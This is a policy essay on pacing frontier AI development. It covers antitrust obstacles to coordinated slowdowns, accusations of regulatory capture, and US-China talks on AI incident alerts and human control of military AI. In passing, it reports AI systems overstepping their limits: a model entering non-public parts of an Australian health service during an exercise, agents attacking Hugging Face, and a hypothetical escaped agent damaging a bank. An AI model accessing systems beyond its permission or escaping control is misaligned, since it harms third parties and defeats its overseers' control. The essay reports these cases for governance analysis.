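If sixty developers were competing, an agreement among four would hardly affect customers, who could buy from the others. When the four include the makers of all the strongest models, customers have few good alternatives. Four executives can also reply to one another in public within an afternoon, which makes it easy for them to reach an agreement and for others to accuse them of having one.

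Antitrust law lets companies watch one another and act alike, as long as they decide separately. But in Fonseca and Normann's experiment, groups of four or more hardly cooperated without talking. If five companies must slow down together, antitrust law may forbid the talks they need to do it.

### What the companies can say in reply

The companies' simplest defence is that they never agreed to anything. Anthropic made its commitment on evaluators unilaterally, and praising a rival's idea does not create a contract. But courts can infer an agreement from conduct. In 1939 the Supreme Court ruled against film distributors that had each complied with a cinema chain's proposal, knowing the others had received it too.

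The companies could also ask a court to use the rule of reason and accept safety as a justification. Felstead doubts that they could rely on this. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause triggered by failed tests, since an AI catastrophe would harm people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would have to be willing to spend years in litigation to find out.

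The companies have a better argument for common safety standards. Amodei's second step would need a standards body to write them, and American law has treated such bodies more leniently since 2004. Courts judge their work by the rule of reason, and a registered body is liable for no more than actual damages. But these protections cover the body, not the companies that take part in it. A standard that specifies which tests a model must pass is much easier to defend than one that limits how fast a company may improve its models.

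A waiver from the administration would help less than Amodei suggests in his essay. The Justice Department can promise not to sue, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still do so, and a waiver would not have stopped the four subscribers. Felstead would welcome new federal guidance on cooperation between competitors, which might persuade some courts, but he considers a law the cleanest solution. If Congress ordered developers to stop when a model passed a certain threshold, those that obeyed would not be conspiring.

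Companies can lobby Congress together for such a law without breaking antitrust rules, even if it would benefit them. This may partly explain why Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned in November to principles for legislation, including a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A law would also address several problems from the other tests, since it would bind Meta whether or not Zuckerberg agreed, and a government could fine a company that broke it.

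### Whether the plan protects the leading companies

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it was steering the rules to its own advantage, and said it was using fear to do so. Hanley and Rao (2026) support stronger antitrust enforcement and come from nearly the opposite political direction. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, they call the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf accepts that Amodei's worries may be sincere but argues that nobody should rely on AI companies to restrain themselves when doing so is against their interests.

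One version of the charge is that safety rules keep small companies out. Anthropic replies that small companies would be exempt. The rules in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply only to models that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, from companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. That is a good answer for startups, but less so for a company that has just crossed the thresholds. If testing and audits cost $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion.

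The other version is that the leaders want protection from one another and from those just behind them. Exempting small companies does not rebut this version. Whether this version is true depends on what the companies limit.

If the companies agree not to go beyond a certain level of capability until they know how to make it safe, a company four months behind the leader can keep going until it reaches that level, and the leader loses its lead. If they instead agree to halve their speed, that company needs eight months to get to where the leader is today, so the leader's advantage lasts twice as long. A speed limit is therefore much better for the company in front, and Amodei, whose company is in front, has proposed one. He may well have other reasons, since a speed limit also gives researchers time to study each new generation of models, and nobody is sure at what level to set a cap.

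Some of his other positions fit the charge badly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying safety law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company mainly interested in protecting itself would probably want the reverse. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points, but thinks that Anthropic's idea of leading by example also means racing towards superintelligence, and that its safety standards are still far too low.

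The best safeguard is to keep any exemption narrow. Companies could discuss dangerous capabilities, tests and the conditions for stopping, but not prices or customers. A government official would attend the discussions, and a record would be made public afterwards. If the leading companies turned down an exemption on those terms, their critics would have a much stronger case.

### Whether anything has slowed down

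The companies have publicly agreed to slow down, but their agreement is poor evidence that they are developing AI more slowly. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained in November that no one knows what pacing means or how it would work. Without a number to compare a company's pace with, nobody can tell whether it is keeping to the agreement.

Counting releases since September isn't enough to show whether the companies have slowed down. If a company releases a major model every three months on average, at irregular intervals, it has a 37% chance of releasing none in any given three months without having slowed down. A new model may also have finished training before the essay appeared. And a company could release fewer models while using better ones internally.

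Test results have a similar problem. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow by 68% in three months. If companies slowed down enough to make the doubling time six months, it would grow by 41%. Even with this large slowdown, the tasks would be only about 16% shorter after three months than without it, and estimates of task length are seldom that precise. After a year, they would be half as long, which researchers could probably detect.

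So far, companies have mostly changed how they let others check on them. Embedded evaluators could make it possible to verify a slowdown, but a company can let them in, hire an auditor, and still develop AI as fast as it can.

The lawsuit gives the companies a reason to leave the question open. Subscribers who want damages have to show that they lost something, and the companies can argue that subscribers have lost nothing because no company has slowed down. A company that did delay a model because its rivals had promised to do the same would be unwise to announce it. Embedded evaluators could still report how fast each company was moving, but their reports might also be used in court.

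## Apply the tests to the talks between the United States and China

On 8 September, four days before Amodei called for a slowdown, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to the think-tank report *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026). But by the end of the month, the United States and China had agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents.

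Talks between two parties are easy to arrange, and Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November. But by Snidal's reasoning, concern for relative gains hinders cooperation most when there are only two parties.

### What each government says it agreed to

Officials from the two countries had already held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, called the results modest. The Geneva channel lapsed when the American president changed, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts.

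Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Asia Society notes that Washington at first issued no matching statement.

By September the two accounts were much closer. Officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington (Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). At the end of the visit both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where China wrote "AI", and promised the next session "by" November instead of "in" November.

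The accounts differed again in November. Bessent said on the 10th that he expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). China's public summary did not list that subject, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

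Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention this agreement. It reports that Xi said the countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. A fuller Chinese-language report, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), adds that Trump proposed more cooperation on "super intelligence", farm goods and energy.

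Bessent may well be right about the military understanding, since official summaries leave things out, but the understanding would be easier to rely on if China had confirmed it.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Regular dialogue on AI | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Testing models before release | Bessent expected to discuss it | Not on the public list of subjects |
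| Humans in major military decisions | Agreed in Shenzhen | Xi called for human control of AI in general |
| Keeping powerful models from non-state actors | On Bessent's agenda in August, no agreement announced | No agreement announced |
| Pacing | Bessent ruled out a pause | No agreement announced |

By 17 November neither government had announced a date for that month's session of the dialogue, and the Chinese reports from Shenzhen don't mention one. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

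### What each country would do without the other

Some warnings are worth giving even to a rival that never gives any in return. Suppose an American AI agent escapes and damages a Chinese bank's computers. If the United States says nothing, there is a 10% chance that China mistakes the incident for a deliberate attack and retaliates, which would do 100 units of harm to the United States. A prompt warning lowers the chance to 3% but does 4 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets. The warning reduces the expected harm from retaliation by 7 units, so the United States gains 3 units overall by giving it, whatever China does in future.

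For this kind of alert, the smallest group that gains is a single country. An agreement still helps, because a warning works better if someone with authority receives and believes it.

Publishing safety research may be similar. The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their work on keeping AI under control. It argues that the United States might benefit from publishing even if China didn't, because the American research would make Chinese developers less likely to lose control of their models.

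The tests are harder to apply to a pause. Bessent's remark implies that the United States would lose by pausing alone, but not whether it would pause if China did. If it would, the two governments mainly need to reassure each other. If it would keep racing, they are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance won't help.

The evidence points more towards the dilemma. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November Bessent said American companies had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Both reasons would still apply if China paused.

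China would not necessarily refuse a slowdown. When a reporter asked about American executives' calls for one, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun neither accepted nor rejected the idea. He called for stronger safeguards and said no single country or company could find a solution on its own (Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026)).

China might gain most if only American companies slowed down. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Communist Party worries more about an American company rushing out an uncontrollable model than about Chinese developers, which it thinks it can manage. American restraint would reduce that danger and give Chinese companies time to catch up.

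### Telling a security threat from technological competition

Around the start of September, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, posted two conditions for talks. One was that the United States distinguish a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition. Observers widely took the post to signal Beijing's position, though it commits the government to less than an official statement would.

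The condition resembles the test of how rivalrous an agreement's payoffs are. With two actors, a government that puts a weight r on relative gains values a deal at its own gain minus r times the other government's gain. The table uses invented gains and sets r at 0.5.

| Deal | American gain | Chinese gain | Value to the United States | Value to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
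| Cap on capability | 2 | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Speed limit | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

Both governments accept the alerts. As among the companies, a cap favours whoever is behind and a speed limit favours whoever is ahead. The United States therefore refuses the cap and China refuses the speed limit, even though either deal would make both countries safer.

A mixture might do better. Suppose American companies halved their speed at once and Chinese companies, starting seven months behind, did the same seven months later. By then the gap would have shrunk to three and a half months of progress at the old pace, which would take China seven months at the new one. China would still be seven months behind, and both countries would be moving at half speed. It is unclear whether either government would accept this, since the American lead in capability would have halved.

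It is often hard to tell which side of China's line a measure falls on. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. American officials defend chip controls on security grounds, while Beijing complains that Washington uses them to hold back Chinese development. The same chips can train a better chatbot or a more dangerous cyberweapon, so the controls serve security and also hold back development. Politics may also have influenced the timing, because spying allegations around Nvidia, which China called a smear, had just made chip sales sensitive.

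The restrictions didn't stop the summit. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, an honour he had not given any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The two governments can evidently compete hard over chips and still talk about accidents.

Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". For now he is mostly right, since neither country gains if a machine starts a war by mistake. But keeping the promise will become a greater disadvantage as AI gets faster. If a system can choose its targets in ten seconds and a person needs ten minutes to check them, each military will worry that the other has secretly dropped the check.

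### What would count as a breach

A country can't break a promise to report serious incidents until "serious incident" has been defined. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would justify using the channel. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes reported that the two countries had still not published a threshold or said who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

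An incident disclosed by OpenAI shows how hard it is to set a threshold for reporting. During an internal exercise in June, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, the United States could have argued for or against reporting the incident. A low threshold might produce hundreds of trivial alerts a year, which officials would learn to ignore. If the threshold were high, each government could say that its own embarrassing incidents fell just below it.

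Having only two parties also does less to help identify the culprit than it would under a limit on computing power. If somebody uses a downloadable Chinese model to attack an American hospital, the attacker could be almost anyone.

The military promise may be even harder to check. Neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), and Bessent described it in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a drone choosing whether to fire. He then said that no major operation should begin without a human, which would let the drone fire on its own once a general had approved the operation. In either case, a rival would find it very hard to prove afterwards that nobody had been in control.

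China's other condition matters most for pacing. According to the CCTV post, the United States should show that its rules bind American companies, and should subject those companies to outside audits, before it asks China to restrict its models. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already done most of this. The administration used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks, and an Illinois law will require independent audits from January 2028.

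That seems generous. The federal arrangements for reviewing new models are voluntary and secret, so China can't see whether they bind anyone. The auditors that American companies have promised to hire would help, especially if they published some of their findings.

The new chip restrictions may make it harder to verify what Chinese companies are doing. If they stop renting computing power abroad and move that work to China, outsiders lose the foreign data centres' records of it.

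### Two vetoes and the agencies behind them

Each government can veto a deal, and each may put one off because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that waiting will improve its terms. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own chips, which suggests that the United States will keep its bargaining power. He also said that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it may buy under licence, as it tried to build its own supply. China may therefore expect to need American chips less each year.

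The AI dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations that Bessent leads, so the two governments can bargain over AI, tariffs and farm goods together. Japan accepted fewer battleships in 1922 in return for limits on American bases, and a similar exchange might be possible here. But a trade quarrel can also disrupt the AI talks, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

Each government also has to get its own agencies to agree. Asia Society argues that an effective negotiator would combine knowledge of how to test models, authority over national security, a grasp of industrial policy, diplomatic skill and access to the top leaders. No agency in either country has all of these.

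In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most expertise in testing frontier models, but it cannot stop a company from releasing one. In April the White House forced out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In China, the diplomats and trade officials who conduct the talks cannot give orders to the military, the security services or the economic planners. China's nearest counterpart to the American centre is a network of institutes, several of which test models, though the network itself does not.

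### Who else would have to take part

The United States and China come closer to being able to pace AI development on their own than to solving most other AI problems alone, because nearly every frontier company answers to one of the two governments. They would still need other countries' help to enforce a limit on computing power, since companies could move training runs to data centres abroad.

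An alert channel needs only two members to prevent a misunderstanding between them, but it doesn't help other countries. Australia, for example, may be the victim of the next incident, and neither government would tell it about the incident under the September agreement.

Of the promises, the military one looks least complete with only two members. If Russia let AI launch major operations and gained an advantage, the American and Chinese armed forces would both press for permission to do the same. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin have held a three-way summit, which ended with calls for fewer nuclear weapons and world peace, so they at least have a place to raise the subject.

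### Whether the theory explains the progress so far

The tests predict that two rivals will agree on alerts before pacing, and this is what happened. Alerts do little to help a competitor catch up, and each side has a selfish reason to give some. Pacing changes who is ahead, depends on inspections that China may not accept, and gives each side a reason to hold out for the version that suits it.

The Center for American Progress report, published before the September summit, allows a slightly stricter check because it proposed five results for the talks. The governments achieved the first, an "AI red phone". They partly achieved the third by arranging further talks, but they did not set up a working group on pacing. They announced no definition of a genuine security threat, no promise to publish safety research and no joint presidential statement on losing control of AI.

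The theory is less accurate about safety research, which should be easy to share because both countries benefit. It also suggests that rivals should readily cooperate to keep dangerous capabilities from everyone else, as the nuclear suppliers did. Bessent put that on the agenda in August, but no agreement followed. One reason may be that downloadable models are central to China's AI strategy, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed. A rule against releasing powerful models would therefore mainly restrict Chinese companies. The lack of agreement fits the theory once we consider whom the rule would restrict, but because failures can be reinterpreted this easily, the theory's successes are only modest evidence for it.

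The successes are also weak evidence, because almost any theory predicts that governments will start with whatever is easiest. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that both sides might want to begin with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust.

Domestic politics explains some things that the number of actors can't. The same two governments held one round of talks in 2024 and created an alert channel in 2026. In the meantime, the US presidency had changed hands and there had been AI incidents, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). A president with different views might have been more willing to discuss pacing.

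Fragmented bureaucracies best explain why the alert channel is unfinished. Rivalry gives neither government much reason to leave a phone unstaffed, but it does give them some reason to keep the threshold vague, since a clear one would oblige them to report things they would rather hide. Even uncontroversial projects, such as joint work on how to test models for biological risks, should move slowly if bureaucracy is the main obstacle, but they should progress while pacing stays stuck if the main obstacle is rivalry.

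The capability gap offers another explanation, since the leader and the follower want different limits. If this is right, pacing should become easier as China catches up, because equal countries can accept equal limits. But pacing should become harder if rivalry is the explanation and a close race makes each side more afraid of a small disadvantage. Seeing how the talks change over a few years of a narrowing gap would help show which explanation is right.

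It may also be too early to judge. The companies' plan for pacing became prominent only in September, and governments seldom negotiate limits on an important technology in ten weeks. Asia Society expects the dialogue to take at least one or two years to produce a working system.

### What a third party could add

When only two rivals pool their figures, each can subtract its own from the published total to find the other's. A third-party inspector could solve this problem by learning in confidence how much computing power each country used for training and announcing only whether each was under its limit. This would reassure both sides without telling either exactly how close the race was.

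A mediator could also help the two countries reach a deal that neither wants to propose first. Suppose both would accept a deal in which the United States relaxes some chip controls and China accepts inspectors. If either proposed it, the other might treat the offer as a starting point and ask for more. A mediator could ask each in private whether it would accept the deal, and tell them the answers only if both said yes.

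Scientists already do some of this informally. The Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin have signed joint statements with Western colleagues on limits AI should not cross. Neither has authority to negotiate, but officials can learn from such contacts which proposals the other side might take seriously.

A third party that both governments trust is harder to find. Camp and Bachman suggest that the United States could work with Britain and Japan if talks with China fail, but both countries are American allies and would be awkward referees. China prefers the United Nations. Guo said in September that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, alongside continued talks between the two countries (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). The Trump administration has shown little enthusiasm for broad multilateral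 rules.

Adding more parties would probably do little to reduce the rivalry, especially if they took sides. If Japan and Britain joined, China might see it as giving the United States two more seats.

Third parties could also create new holdouts. If each party independently has a 90% chance of accepting a text, two parties will both accept it 81% of the time, seven will all accept it 48% of the time, and twenty will all accept it only 12% of the time. An observer or inspector without a vote adds no such risk, so third parties would probably be useful mainly in roles without a veto.

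### The best case for two parties and for more

Two countries can reach a deal quickly. Bessent discussed the alert channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the September summit, and the White House announced it less than a week later. Together the two countries have about four-fifths of the world's AI computing power and nearly all the companies at the frontier, so their restraint would remove most of the immediate danger even if no other country signed. They could also share details that would be unsafe to send to fifty governments, such as exactly how an AI system escaped. Each also has good reason to take the other's warnings seriously, because each could do the other great harm.

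This case is most persuasive for crisis messages and a first agreement on pacing, because the two governments may not have time to wait for other countries to approve either.

A wider deal has a better chance of lasting. The Geneva talks lapsed after one change of president, and any two-country agreement ends when either country leaves. With more members, other governments could keep the inspectors, testing methods and contacts in place until a country that had left returned. A wider deal could also include the countries that host rented data centres or supply chipmaking machines. Without those countries, a limit on computing power would have many loopholes.

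Alerts would also reach more of the potential victims. Ten countries would need 45 hotlines to connect every pair, but only ten to connect each country to a shared centre, which could pass on a warning without the secret details.

China also has a diplomatic reason to want more members. Its foreign ministry said in June that AI "should not be owned by major countries" (Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026)), which would be awkward to repeat after signing an exclusive deal with the United States. The two governments could avoid this problem by settling the terms themselves and letting other countries join later without a vote on those terms. Other countries might resent having no vote, but they would have more reason to join if members received the alerts, took part in the inspections and had access to the safety research.
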